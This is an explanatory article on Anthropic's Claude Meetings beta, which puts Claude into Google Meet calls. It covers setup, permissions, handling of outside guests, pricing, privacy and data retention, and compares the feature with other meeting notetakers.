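# Claude Meetings: Claude as a visible participant in video calls

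## What is Claude Meetings, and how do assistants get into video calls?

Claude Meetings is a feature that lets Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, join a video call as a visible participant, listed among the attendees as a person would be. While people talk, Claude takes notes, answers questions in writing, and builds documents and whiteboards that the team can edit. The feature is in beta and is available only on Google Meet and only to customers on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans.

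Anthropic sells Team and Enterprise subscriptions to organizations. Enterprise builds on Team's features, according to Anthropic's help pages. On both plans, an administrator, or owner, controls the settings for everyone on the account. *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* (Sugue, 2026) reports that people on a Team plan can invite Claude unless an administrator turns the feature off, while people on an Enterprise plan can't invite Claude until an administrator turns it on.

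A connector lets Claude read from or act in another service, such as a calendar, a file store or the workplace chat app Slack. An artifact is something Claude makes that people can open and edit, such as a slide deck or a whiteboard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026) gives the example of a team planning a customer event. Claude finds last year's cost through a connector, and the plan it drafts from the discussion is an artifact.

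### Two announcements in one week

Anthropic announced Claude Meetings twice. The company first previewed it on Tuesday 10 November 2026, as part of a larger launch of office tools, and its product post listed Claude Meetings as "coming soon". Anthropic gave no release date and named no call platform, as EconoTimes noted in *Anthropic Plans Claude Meetings to Produce Notes and Revise Work Files* (2026).

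EconoTimes added that Reuters and Axios were reporting a beta for Team and Enterprise customers that would start with Google Meet. Lacsina (2026) wrote the same day, in *Claude can now join work meetings and complete tasks as you talk*, that Anthropic had already launched the feature. Levytam (2026) kept to Anthropic's own wording in *Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets and Whiteboards, Previews Meetings*.

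Anthropic opened the beta on 12 November, so articles that give 10 November as the launch date are two days early. The company wrote that day that the feature was "starting to roll out", so some customers may have waited longer.

The preview also fell on the day Anthropic began its roadshow, the investor presentations a company gives before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic hoped to raise up to $64.4 billion at a valuation of $1.02 trillion, according to a Reuters report that the Deccan Chronicle ran as *Anthropic Brings Claude To Google Meet To Tackle Tasks Live* (2026). The timing may be a coincidence, but a company seeking investors has an obvious reason to show them products for large employers.

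During a call, Claude can make some of the same things as it does in the other products launched on 10 November. One of these, Claude Whiteboards, is a shared board. Someone talks through a messy plan, and Claude lays it out as a timeline with owners and dates while colleagues edit alongside. Anthropic's *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026) describes a retrospective, a meeting where a team looks back on its work, in which everyone adds notes to the board and Claude groups them by theme and drafts action items for each person. People can drag a box around part of the board and ask about just that part. When they finish, Claude can turn the board into a document or a slide deck, or move it into an outside whiteboard tool such as Miro or Lucid.

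Claude Sheets does something similar for spreadsheets. If someone asks for a hiring budget, for example, Claude builds a sheet with tabs, formulas and drop-down menus. It outlines each cell it later edits so that people can follow the changes. Anthropic says the sheets have only simple functions for now and suggests exporting to Excel for anything more. Both products are in beta on every paid plan, so they are easier to get than Meetings.

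Vonk (2026), in *Claude gets Sheets, Whiteboards and Data*, sees the launch as giving people who don't write code an ability much like one programmers already had. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, programmers could take a working page out of a session and share it with their team.

### Three places to get the sound

Software that takes notes on a call needs the call's audio. It can get the audio from the call platform, by joining the call as a participant, or by capturing sound from the speakers and microphone of one person's computer. The method largely determines what the other people on the call see.

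Google Meet has a built-in notetaker, "Take notes for me", which runs on Google's AI assistant Gemini and doesn't join the call as an extra attendee. Someone can start it with a button in the call window, the organizer can schedule it in the calendar event, or an administrator can make it start automatically for certain meetings. According to Google's help page, Meet tells all participants that note-taking is on and shows a pencil icon on every screen. Anyone from the host's organization can stop the notes, unless the host has turned on host controls, in which case only the host and co-hosts can. A guest from another company has to ask one of them to stop the notes.

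Shortly after the call ends, the notes arrive as a Google Doc in the organizer's Drive folder. The feature supports eight spoken languages, but only one per meeting, and the recommended meeting length is between 15 minutes and 8 hours. It was only for businesses until 29 June 2026, when Google (2026) extended it to subscribers of its AI Pro and Ultra plans for meetings they host.

Fireflies and Otter, two companies that sell notetakers, can send a bot into a call. The Fireflies bot appears in the participant list as "Fireflies.ai Notetaker" and works with Zoom, Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Webex, among others. Some platforms first ask people to approve the recording. On those platforms, according to the Fireflies consent guide, the bot joins only if "someone" clicks to allow it, which suggests that one click can admit it for everyone. A user can stop the recording by removing the bot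 through the participant list or with a command in the meeting chat.

Carleton College, in the United States, ran its own tests on Otter after a faculty member reported an incident with it, and describes them in *An uninvited guest*. The Otter app announced itself, appeared in the attendee list and had to wait for the host to let it in. The college could not get it into a call entirely undetected. But Otter's Chrome extension recorded a Google Meet session without notifying anyone else, and the recorder on Otter's website did the same in both Meet and Zoom. People who are told that Otter is being used on a call therefore need to know which Otter product it is to judge whether they would be notified of a recording.

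Granola captures what the user's computer plays and what its microphone picks up, so it works the same way on Zoom, on Meet or in person. In *Why Granola doesn't use a bot*, founders Pedregal and Stephenson write that bots cannot attend in-person meetings and behave differently from one platform to the next. They also dislike the bot itself, which they call a "creepy third party lurking in the corner of every call."

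Granola acknowledges a drawback, which is that other people on a call cannot automatically see the app at work. To address this, it can post a message in the meeting chat and put a watermark on the user's video. Each appears only if the user has turned it on or an administrator on Granola's Enterprise plan has enforced it for the whole workspace. Otherwise, the other people on the call see nothing and depend on the user to tell them. Granola also acknowledges that the message and the watermark "give notice, not agreement". Interviewing Pedregal for the newsletter Platformer, Newton remarked that people have feelings about the choice to be invisible. Class actions are pending against both Granola and Otter, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg discusses in *What the Granola class action means for companies*.

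These categories describe individual sessions better than companies. Fireflies sells a bot, but it also has a desktop app that captures calls without one and relies on consent notices that the host configures. Zoom builds an assistant into its own calls, and UW-Madison's instructions for its Zoom users explain how to send it into a Teams or Google Meet call as a guest.

Claude Meetings adds Claude to the call as a participant that everyone can see in the attendee list, and Claude posts a notice in the call's chat when it joins. This makes it more like the Fireflies bot than Granola. Claude also serves a group, while Granola serves the person who installed it. Granola's *Getting consent* says that notes stay private to that person unless they share them. With Claude, colleagues can ask it questions out loud or in the chat, and the people from the organization who were on the invitation can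 open the notes afterwards and edit what Claude made.

Anthropic also wants Claude to do more during the call than a notetaker usually does. Reuters described the aim as moving AI in meetings from recording and summarizing to doing the work that follows. Joining as a visible participant suits that aim, because a team can hardly give instructions to software that only one member can see.

### What Claude could do with meetings before

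Well before Claude could attend meetings, people could use it to summarize them. The simplest method, which needed no special feature, was to give Claude the transcript after the call and ask for a summary. Syracuse University's *Meeting Summaries with Claude* explains how to do this and describes the method's limits. Automatic transcripts cover only the main meeting room, so the summary misses breakout room discussions unless someone takes notes by hand or reports back to the main room. A poor transcript also leads to a poor summary, and Claude can miss nuance or context even when the transcript is good.

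Connectors removed the need to copy and paste. Most of them use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a shared standard for linking AI systems to outside software. The company behind the software publishes a set of small tools, each of which does one job, and Claude calls the ones it needs. For example, Anthropic's *Fathom* lists seven tools for Fathom, another meeting notetaker, including one that searches meetings, one that finds a person and one that fetches a transcript. If a user asks what a client objected to last month, Claude can search for the right call, fetch its transcript and answer from the text without the user opening Fathom.

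Fireflies said in an August 2025 press release that it was the first AI meeting tool in Claude's connector directory. Zoom followed on 9 April 2026, giving Claude access to its meeting summaries, transcripts, recordings and scheduling in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks (Zoom, 2026). Customers need a Zoom license to use the integration.

What Claude gets varies a good deal from one connector to the next:

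- The connector in Anthropic's *Read AI* has only two tools, one to list meetings and one to open a meeting, but it passes along engagement metrics as well as the transcript and action items.
- The one in Anthropic's *Granola* can include slides and charts from the call, provided the user has turned on a setting called Snapshots.

Anthropic tells users on the Fathom and Read AI pages to connect only to developers they trust, because it does not control which tools those developers offer and cannot verify that the tools will work as intended.

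People seem to use these links. Pedregal told Newton that MCP usage was Granola's fastest-growing chart, and gave a plausible reason. AI agents start without any information about the person they work for, and transcripts are an easy way to provide it. But with every one of these connectors, another company's software had to record the meeting first, and Claude worked from that record. If nobody had asked about the budget during the call, Claude could point out the gap only once it had the transcript.

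The other forerunner is Claude Tag, which dates from June 2026 and puts Claude into Slack for Team and Enterprise customers. Anyone in a channel can type @Claude, and Claude reads the thread and replies where everyone can see. Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* presents it as a shared resource for the channel. It remembers earlier conversations there and can act on standing instructions without a new request. It can also prepare people for a call by gathering customer records, recent threads and call history.

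Claude Meetings extends that idea of one assistant for a whole group from typed conversation to speech, but it handles access differently. Claude Tag has its own accounts in a company's systems, which an administrator sets up once for everybody. On a call, Claude uses the connected tools of the person who asks, with that person's permission. The reason may be practical, since a voice on a call is harder to match to an account than a Slack message is. For now, Claude asks for confirmation each time someone makes such a request out loud.

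Anthropic says it is working with Granola, Fireflies, Otter and others so that customers will soon be able to send transcripts from Claude to the notetaking tools they already have. Several of these companies had supplied transcripts to Claude for about a year, and now that Claude joins calls itself, they also compete with it to produce them.

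## What does Claude do before, during and after a call?

Digital Matters' *Claude Meetings in Google Meet* (2026) reports the steps of a call from Anthropic's help article, "Use Claude Meetings". This is therefore a second-hand account of how the company describes its own product. A real call may go less smoothly, for example when people talk over each other.

### Before the call

Claude finds meetings through Google Calendar, so an owner has to turn on the calendar connector for the organization before members can use it. Each member then connects their own calendar. Anthropic's *Google Calendar integration* gives the general steps: the member opens the connector settings in claude.ai, finds Google Calendar, clicks "Connect", signs in to Google and grants the permissions.

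After that, the member goes to Meetings in Claude, picks a meeting and clicks "Add Claude". According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), this works in Claude and Claude Desktop. The entry doesn't mention the phone apps.

The calendar event probably also gives Claude the link to the call. Its guest list determines who in the organization can open the meeting page, which is the claude.ai page that holds the meeting's notes, transcript, action items and anything Claude built. A careless invitation can therefore let the wrong colleague read the notes.

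Members can turn on auto-join, which makes Claude enter their scheduled calls automatically. Digital Matters lists two versions, one for all meetings and one that excludes one-on-ones. The exception makes sense because managers and staff tend to discuss pay, performance or illness in one-on-ones, and few people would want a transcript of that.

Anthropic says Claude joins "when someone adds it or has auto-join on". That wording doesn't limit the choice to the organizer, so one colleague's auto-join setting may be enough to bring Claude into a meeting that someone else called.

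Anthropic asks users to make sure everyone accepts being transcribed before adding Claude or turning on auto-join. Techkoll's *Anthropic låter Claude delta i Google Meet och slår ihop chatt* (2026), an AI-written, human-reviewed article on a Swedish news site, repeats this advice. The advice is much easier to follow when adding Claude by hand, because the user is dealing with one meeting and can see its guest list. Someone who turns on auto-join decides once for future calls, including ones that haven't been scheduled and may involve people they haven't met.

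### When Claude joins

Claude appears in the participant list and posts its notice in the chat. Anthropic doesn't mention whether a host has to let Claude in first, as hosts had to do with the Otter app in Carleton College's tests.

Claude then follows what people show as well as what they say. Besides the transcript, it writes short descriptions of what was on a shared screen. These should help with the notes, since a transcript of someone saying "this figure looks wrong" is of little use without a record of the figure.

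### Asking Claude a question

A person can ask a question aloud by saying "Claude" first, or type it in Google Meet's chat. Either way, Claude normally answers in the chat.

Anthropic doesn't say why Claude answers in writing by default. The most likely reason is that a spoken answer would make everyone stop and listen, even if only one person wanted to know. People can ignore a written answer until they need it, and a sum of money or a list of dates is easier to read than to remember. But people watching a shared screen may not notice a written answer, and someone who has dialed in by phone can't read it. "By default" suggests that Claude can answer another way, or will be able to, but every answer in Anthropic's example of a call is written.

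Everyone on the call can see what Claude posts in the chat, so a latecomer who asks Claude what they missed is asking in front of everybody. This is mostly an advantage for a shared assistant, because colleagues can correct a wrong answer as soon as it appears, but it makes Claude less useful for questions people are embarrassed to ask.

According to Digital Matters, Anthropic doesn't say on its pages whether the feature is limited to certain languages or regions. A team that switches between French and English during a call will have to test whether Claude can handle both.

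### Building a document while people talk

During a call, people can say "Claude, make a doc" or "Claude, make a whiteboard" to start one. Claude can also make slides. It attaches each one to the meeting page, where invitees from the organization can edit it while the conversation continues.

Such a short request can work because Claude has been following the discussion. In an ordinary chat, someone who wants a project plan has to type out the background or attach files. On a call, colleagues have already said much of it aloud, and Claude writes up what they have said so far.

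The timing of a request therefore matters. If someone asks for a plan ten minutes into a call, the draft will cover only the discussion so far and may include ideas the team later drops. Anthropic describes Claude as working on artifacts "live", but doesn't explain whether it revises a document on its own as the discussion moves on or waits for someone to ask. It is safer to assume that it waits, and to reread the document before the call ends.

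Most of the editing tools are older than Claude Meetings. Anthropic says that since June 2026 users have been able to highlight part of a draft, type the change they want and have Claude make it there. In September the company added Claude Docs and Claude Slides, which people can edit directly or with Claude's help. Both were then in beta for Enterprise customers, so an Enterprise team that asks for slides on a call may be using two unfinished products.

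A colleague who joins late through a forwarded link can read Claude's answers in the Meet chat, but may be unable to open the plan that everyone else is editing because they aren't on the invitation. Someone can fix this by sharing the plan from the meeting page. An invited colleague who skips the call can still open and edit the plan.

The draft's quality depends partly on the model that writes it, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed which model runs Claude Meetings. Neither the announcement nor the release notes name one. Anthropic has named the model for some other products in its release notes. In October 2025 it listed Haiku 4.5 as the default for Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, and in February 2026 it listed Opus 4.6 as the model in Claude for Excel.

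The choice of model isn't obvious. Anthropic sells Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, as its fastest and cheapest small model, meant for high-volume work, and following hours of speech fits that description. Opus 5.5 costs more but would probably write a better plan. Anthropic may well use a small model to follow the conversation and a larger one to draft, but that is a guess. Since July, enterprise administrators have been able to restrict which models their members use, but it is unclear whether those restrictions apply to calls.

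### Whose tools Claude uses

Claude needs a connector for requests that require information nobody has said aloud, or an action outside the call, such as sending a Slack message. But the people on a call rarely have the same access to their company's systems. A finance director can open files that a new designer can't, yet either of them can make a request by saying "Claude".

Under Anthropic's rule, Claude uses the tools of whoever is asking, and a request goes roughly like this:

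1. Someone asks for something that requires a connector.
2. Claude establishes who is asking. The name on a typed message presumably settles this. If the request was spoken, Claude asks for confirmation of who is speaking, and for now it does so every time.
3. If the person hasn't given permission before, Claude asks for it. A yes also covers later requests.
4. Claude uses that person's tools to find the information or take the action. If it posts an answer in the chat, everyone on the call can read it.

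The extra check for speech protects people who have already given permission. If a voice alone were enough, Claude might mistake the designer for the finance director, who gave permission last month, and open the director's files. Anthropic's phrase "for now" suggests the company hopes to drop the check eventually, perhaps once Claude is better at telling speakers apart.

The rule controls whose access Claude uses, but not who sees the result. If the finance director asks what the company spends on salaries in one department, Claude can look it up with the director's permission and post the figure where the designer will read it. The designer then knows a number from a file they couldn't open. After the director's first approval, a typed request may not trigger another prompt, so the director may not get another chance to consider who else is on the call.

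In this respect, Claude is less cautious on calls than in ordinary chats. Anthropic's help page for Google connectors says that Claude normally needs a user's explicit approval for each action. Users can instead choose Auto mode, in which Claude may act without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Lasting approval given on a call is closer to Auto mode than to the normal setting, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the same check applies there.

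It also isn't clear how much one approval covers. Someone who lets Claude look up a file may not expect to have approved Slack messages as well. The difference matters because people can ignore a wrong figure in the chat, but a message to the wrong Slack channel is hard to take back. Until Anthropic clarifies this, it is safer to assume that one approval covers a broad range of actions.

A yes has some limits. According to Anthropic's general guidance on connectors, Claude's connector settings can narrow a person's access but never extend it beyond what the original system allows. On Enterprise plans, administrators choose a connector's permission for members, and a member's custom role can also limit it. Claude applies the stricter of the two, so requests from a member whose role is set to "Needs approval" still need approval even if an administrator has chosen "Always allow". If this also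 applies on calls, Claude may ask some Enterprise users for approval even after an earlier yes. Owners also have a separate setting for members' connectors in meetings, according to Digital Matters.

### Planning a customer event with Claude

Anthropic's example of a team planning a customer event shows how these pieces fit together. The team makes four requests during one call:

| Request | What Claude works from | What Claude produces | Who sees it |
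|---|---|---|---|
| Start a doc for the plan | What the team has said so far | A written plan | Teammates on the invitation, who can edit it |
| What did last year's event cost? | The connected tools of the person asking, after they approve | The cost and a comparison with the current plan | Everyone on the call can see the cost in the chat |
| Put the timeline on a whiteboard | The team's discussion of the schedule | A whiteboard | Teammates on the invitation, who can edit it |
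| Share a recap with the team | Presumably the whole conversation | A recap | The team, by a route Anthropic doesn't specify |

The budget question best justifies having Claude on the call. Claude finds last year's cost and compares it with the plan the team started minutes earlier, while the people who can change the plan are still talking. If last year's event cost twice as much as the new budget allows, they can deal with it during the call. An ordinary notetaker could record the question, and someone would look up the answer the next day.

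The comparison is useful only if the number is right, and Claude might find a draft budget instead of the final one, or the right file for the wrong year. In ordinary chats, Claude's answers from Google connectors include links to the original emails or documents where available, according to Anthropic's help page. The event example doesn't mention a link. Even with one, colleagues without access to the file couldn't check the figure, so the person who approved the lookup should probably open the source before the team relies on it.

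By the third request, the team has a document and a whiteboard about the same event. If someone drags the venue booking from March to April on the whiteboard, the document may still list it for March. Anthropic says the team works on the schedule alongside the document but doesn't say whether Claude keeps the two consistent.

Somebody also has to ask for each of the four things. Claude writes the notes and action items automatically, but in the example it doesn't interrupt to point out that the budget looks low or that nobody has mentioned a date. The team gets the comparison with last year because one person thought to ask for it. Anthropic also chose a favorable example, with clear requests and a cost that somebody had on file.

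### Pausing Claude or removing it

People can pause Claude, ask it to leave or remove it from the meeting page. Otherwise it can stay for up to eight hours, according to Digital Matters. The limit could affect an all-day workshop, but it also means Claude won't stay indefinitely in a call someone forgot to end.

It's unclear from Digital Matters' list of controls whether Claude stops transcribing when paused or only stops answering. Pausing may therefore not be enough when a conversation turns to something sensitive, such as a colleague's health. A team that wants to be certain can remove Claude for that part of the call and add it again afterwards, or hold the conversation somewhere else.

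Anyone who can open the meeting page can remove Claude there. Outside guests normally can't open it, so a guest who objects to Claude would have to ask someone else to remove it. Because Claude is a participant in the call, the host can presumably also remove it through Google Meet, like any other participant.

### After the call

People from the organization who were invited to the call get a recap email with a link to the meeting page, so they don't have to remember where the notes are. The email also reaches those who didn't attend. It seems to be separate from the recap in the event example, which someone requests before the call ends.

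The meeting page keeps the artifacts with the notes and transcript of the discussion that produced them. If a colleague opens the event plan a week later and wonders why the team chose a smaller venue, they can look for the reason there. With a separate notetaker and document, they would first have to work out which meeting the decision came from.

Anthropic says that people can also ask Claude about past meetings they attended. Claude now has its own record of the call to answer from, but it still can't report a reason that nobody gave. If the team chose the smaller venue because everyone privately knew that the larger one was a disaster last year, the transcript will show only the choice.

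"Part of" is a little vague. Invited colleagues can open the meeting page whether or not they attended the meeting, and those who missed it have the most to gain from asking questions. Sugue describes the people who return to the page more narrowly, as those who took part in the meeting.

Claude lists the action items, but Anthropic doesn't describe it carrying them out on its own after the call. A person can give one to Claude as a new task. For example, someone who left the event meeting with the job of comparing caterers could give that research to Claude the same afternoon, then add Claude to the next planning call from the calendar in claude.ai. Techkoll reports that Anthropic is merging ordinary chat with Claude Cowork, so people can ask a quick question or request a whole report in the same conversation and get an editable file back. On Team plans, the merged version was due to switch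 on by default on 1 December 2026 unless an owner kept it off.

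## Who can switch it on, what does it cost, and may it join calls with outsiders?

Team and Enterprise plans start with different settings for Claude Meetings. Digital Matters takes these defaults from Anthropic's help article:

| Setting | Team plan | Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Meetings | On for everyone; an owner can turn it off | Off; an owner can turn it on for all or part of the organization |
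| Calls with outside guests | Allowed (Anthropic's announcement gives a different default) | Internal calls only |
| Members' connectors in meetings | Owners have a setting; default unknown | Owners have a setting; default unknown |

Anthropic hasn't explained why the plans have different defaults. Large companies often want their lawyers and security staff to review a tool that transcribes employees before anyone uses it, which could explain why the feature starts off for Enterprise customers. With the Team default, an owner who missed the launch may first learn of the feature when Claude joins a call.

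Even on a Team plan, the feature won't work until an owner enables the Google Calendar connector. Anthropic also excludes some organizations from the beta because of their data arrangements, such as zero data retention.

### Who can change the settings

Owners can open the Claude Meetings settings page, and so can anyone whose custom role includes Owner access, a beta permission that carries all of an Owner's administrative powers. People with the built-in Admin role can't open it, according to Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans*. Anthropic is therefore a little misleading when it says in its announcement that an "admin" can change these settings.

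Anyone with full control of an organization's identity and access settings could also give themselves that permission, because they can edit roles, including their own, and turn on Owner access. Anthropic advises customers to reserve this control for trusted security and IT staff. A company checking who could let Claude into client calls should count anyone with this control as well as its owners.

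Only Enterprise plans have custom roles, so a Team owner seems able to turn the feature on only for everyone or no one, while an Enterprise owner can start with one department, such as sales. The Enterprise owner first turns the feature on for the organization, because a role can't grant a feature that is off for the whole organization. The owner then creates a role that includes the feature, assigns it to the sales group and sets those members' accounts to "Custom". Role changes can take up to 15 minutes to reach people.

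A trial like this can reach more people than the owner intended. Roles only add permissions, so if one of a person's roles includes Claude Meetings, another role can't take it away. Some companies have roles set to "All capabilities", which pick up new features automatically, including betas. Everyone with such a role gets Claude Meetings as soon as the owner turns it on for the organization.

Custom roles also have no effect on people who hold the ordinary User role. It isn't clear whether those people get Claude Meetings once the organization's setting is on, so an owner planning a small trial should check this first. For a member with a custom role, the owner can open "View effective role" next to their name to see their features and the role that grants each one.

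### What members decide for themselves

Once the feature is available, members decide when to add, pause or remove Claude and whether to use auto-join. They also decide whether Claude may use their connectors, within the owner's limits. They can't overrule the owner on outside guests.

On Enterprise plans, members can generally turn off a feature in their own settings even if their role grants it. Most features then stop affecting them. Turning off Claude Meetings stops members from inviting Claude, but it probably doesn't stop Claude from transcribing them when a colleague brings it into a call they both attend.

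### Calls with outside guests

Anthropic says in its announcement that, by default, Claude stays out of a call if the invitation includes anyone from outside the organization, and leaves if an outsider joins partway through. If an owner allows guests, Claude posts its notice in the chat but doesn't reply there. The notes and transcript include what the guests say.

Claude's silence in the chat protects the company that uses it, since a reply drawn from a finance director's files would otherwise reach the client too. But the team also loses the quick answers that set Claude apart from an ordinary notetaker, and Anthropic doesn't mention another place where Claude might reply on these calls. Claude can presumably still build documents, since those are on a meeting page that guests can't open.

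Accounts differ on whether Team plans start with this restriction. Anthropic's 12 November announcement describes it as the default without distinguishing between plans. Digital Matters, with information as of 16 November, says that Team plans allow outside guests from the start and that only Enterprise plans are initially limited to internal calls.

Two other articles don't settle the matter. Sugue gives the same rule as the announcement and doesn't separate the plans either. Techkoll used the help article for other details, but it cites The Decoder, a news site, for the rule on guests. The Decoder reported that Claude stays out of calls with outsiders by default. Anthropic's page on custom roles doesn't settle it either, because it covers only Enterprise plans, where the sources agree.

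The Team default remains uncertain. Anthropic may have described the Enterprise default in its announcement as if it applied to everyone, or it may have changed the Team default after launch. Digital Matters may also have misread the help article, although it gives a separate default for each plan, which makes a mistake less likely.

A Team owner can check whether Claude can join calls with guests in Organization settings, under Products, then Claude Meetings (beta). Until then, it is safer to assume that it can. An owner who wrongly assumes it can't may unintentionally let Claude transcribe a client, while the opposite mistake only means that Claude misses a client call. With auto-join on, Claude could transcribe the client without anyone adding it to the call.

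It's also unclear how Claude recognizes an outsider. A freelancer who joins internal calls from a personal Google account might count as one, and could then keep Claude out of every call they attend. Someone who dials in by phone may be harder to classify, because there may be no email address to check. A team that regularly works with contractors should test this before relying on Claude for its notes.

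### A client joins halfway through

Suppose the team planning the customer event has been talking for half an hour, and Claude has drafted a plan. A colleague then lets the client into the call to settle the venue.

If the owner has limited Claude to internal calls, Claude leaves when the client joins. The draft and the notes so far should still be on the meeting page, but Claude misses the decision about the venue, so someone has to write it down. Anthropic doesn't specify how quickly Claude leaves, so the client's first words might still reach the transcript. It's also unclear whether Claude returns by itself when the client hangs up, so the team should probably expect to add it again.

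If the owner allows guests, Claude stays and transcribes the client along with everyone else. But it stops replying in the chat, so a colleague who asks what last year's event cost won't get an answer there. If someone asked before the client arrived, the figure is already in the chat, and the client may be able to read it, depending on what Google Meet shows people who join late.

The client may also have missed Claude's notice. Claude posts it on joining, which in this case was half an hour before the client arrived, and Anthropic doesn't mention a second notice for latecomers. The client can still see Claude in the list of participants, but a colleague should tell them about the transcript. The client can't open the meeting page to check how the notes report what they said.

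On an Enterprise plan, whether Claude stays when an outside guest joins may also depend on who added it. Anthropic lists "Meetings with external guests" as a separate permission from Claude Meetings itself. Claude would presumably stay when a client joined if a sales manager with both permissions had added it, but leave if it had been added by a designer with only the basic permission. Roles set to "All capabilities" include both permissions, so an owner who allows guests for the organization also allows them for everyone with such a role.

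### What it costs

Claude Meetings has no separate subscription fee during the beta. A Team plan in the United States starts at $25 per person per month, or $20 with annual billing, for at least two people (Blake, 2026, *Claude Meetings Brings Live AI Help to Google Meet*). The cheapest way to get Claude Meetings therefore costs $480 a year.

Blake gives no price for the Enterprise plan. Since February 2026, a small firm that wants to control access by role has been able to buy that plan on Anthropic's website without going through the sales team.

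The plan covers some uses of Claude in a call, while others can cost more:

- **Notes and transcripts** carry no extra charge during the beta.
- **Written answers** are also included, unless Claude uses a connector to find the answer.
- **Connector use** counts against the customer's plan and can add charges.
- **Artifacts made in calls**, such as documents and whiteboards, are free through 10 February 2027.

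In the example, the event plan and the whiteboard would cost nothing extra for now. The question about last year's cost would count against the Claude plan, because Claude has to look the figure up. That usage presumably belongs to the person who asked, since Claude works with that person's tools. A team that judges the feature only by its free uses would miss much of its value.

Artifacts are free for 90 days after launch, and neither Sugue nor Blake gives a price after that. Notes and transcripts are free only "during the beta", which has no announced end date. A team that gets used to Claude drafting a plan on every call could have to start paying for those plans in February, and perhaps for notes and transcripts when the beta ends.

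### Other platforms and availability

Google Meet was still the only supported platform on 16 November, according to Digital Matters. Anthropic says support for others is "coming soon", but it hasn't named Zoom or Microsoft Teams or given a date. It also hasn't given launch dates for individual countries. Blake notes that Canada is a supported market for Claude but gives no date for Meetings there.

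Companies that hold their calls on Zoom can still use the Zoom connector to give Claude a transcript afterwards. In July, Anthropic let Claude manage calendar events through the Microsoft 365 connector, but that doesn't let Claude join a Teams call.

Google Meet customers have had at least one interruption. Anthropic's *Claude unable to join meetings* (2026) records that on 16 November, four days after launch, the company began investigating a fault that prevented Claude from joining new calls. Claude stayed on calls it had already joined. Two minutes after its first notice, Anthropic added that it was looking into reports of slow or faulty service on claude.ai, where the meeting pages are. One fault in the first week is not surprising for a beta, but a team that relies on auto-join should check that Claude has arrived before it stops taking its own notes.

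## What does it save, who can see it, and how long is it kept?

During a call, Claude follows speech, typed messages and shared screens. Anthropic says that Claude afterwards keeps a transcript, a summary and written descriptions of the screens, but no audio recording.

Claude still has to process the sound to transcribe it, and Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement how soon it discards the sound. ChatGPT also has a feature that transcribes meetings, called record mode. OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* says the company deletes audio files immediately after transcription.

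Anthropic doesn't list video or screenshots among the things Claude saves, so Claude probably keeps a description of a slide but no picture of it. The list doesn't include the call's chat either. Claude reads the chat, since people can type questions there, but it's unclear whether the transcript includes a comment typed to a colleague.

### Settling a dispute without a recording

Claude Meetings saves a transcript and a summary but no recording, so colleagues have only their memories to check the transcript against. Suppose the team planning the customer event agrees on a catering budget aloud. The transcript has "fifteen thousand", but a week later the finance director insists the figure was fifty thousand. The team can check that the summary matches the transcript, but they can't replay the call to hear which figure was said.

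Invited colleagues can edit what Claude made, though Anthropic doesn't specify whether this includes the transcript. If they can edit the transcript, the finance director could change the disputed line, and colleagues might not know the original wording. If they can't, a wrong line stays in the record. The best protection is to read and correct the notes soon after the call, while people still remember what they said.

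Screen descriptions are easier to check, because the original slide or spreadsheet usually still exists. A team that needs an exact record of what people said could also record the call in Google Meet, but the team would then have the audio that Claude avoids keeping.

It makes sense not to keep audio, because a recording captures a speaker's tone of voice and a thief could use it to imitate them. But a transcript still contains names, quotations and figures, and it's much quicker to search than a recording. Someone who wants to know what colleagues said about an employee can find every mention of the name in seconds.

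Screen descriptions may also include things nobody meant to discuss. If a presenter shares a whole screen while looking for the right file, Claude might describe a salary spreadsheet that was open for a few seconds. Anthropic doesn't explain how detailed the descriptions are or how often Claude writes them. Presenters can reduce the risk by sharing a single window.

### Who can open the meeting page

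Invited colleagues can open the meeting page, and so can others in the organization if someone shares it with them. Blake reports that the page stays within the organization.

Anthropic doesn't specify who may share the page. If every invitee can, the people on a call can't be sure who will read what they said. For example, a manager might share the page to show their team its action items. The team could then also read the transcript, because Anthropic doesn't mention a way to share one without the other. Copying the action items into a message would be safer.

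Once someone pastes part of a transcript into an email, the meeting page's restrictions no longer protect that text, and the email can be sent to anyone.

Anthropic doesn't mention owners when it describes who can see a meeting page, but this doesn't guarantee that an employer can't read the transcript. Companies often have other ways to retrieve work records, and some competing products provide one for meetings. On ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, for instance, record mode's transcripts are available through OpenAI's Compliance API, which lets compliance software collect data from a company's account.

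It's also unclear when Anthropic's staff may read a transcript. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, set strict limits on staff access. Employees could see a conversation only if Anthropic's systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations with tools that prevented copying, and a log recorded every access. But Anthropic wrote those rules for customers with zero data retention who used its most capable models, and customers with zero data retention can't use Claude Meetings. Other customers may have similar protection but would need to confirm it with Anthropic.

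### What an outside guest can do

Outside guests can't open the meeting page, even when the transcript includes what they said. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe a way for them to correct or delete anything. A client who thinks Claude misquoted them would have to ask someone at the host company to send the relevant passage and fix it.

If a guest went directly to Anthropic, it would probably refer them back to the company that hosted the call, provided it treats meetings the way it treats Claude Tag, its assistant for Slack. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, guests' messages become part of Claude Tag's transcripts, and Anthropic holds them as the customer's data.

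Privacy law may give guests further rights. In the European Union, for example, people can ask an organization for a copy of their personal data, ask it to correct mistakes and sometimes have the data erased. A legal request is a slow way to check a detail such as a delivery date, so a guest who wants a reliable account of the call is still better off taking their own notes.

### How long Anthropic keeps it

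Anthropic gives no retention period in the security and privacy section of its announcement. *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* give Anthropic's general rules for business customers, but neither mentions meetings.

| Subject | Anthropic's general rule | How it might apply to a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Default period on Enterprise plans | Anthropic keeps chats, projects and artifacts indefinitely | Probably covers documents made in a call; unclear for transcripts |
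| Custom period on Enterprise plans | An owner can set a period of at least 30 days | Probably covers documents made in a call; unclear for transcripts |
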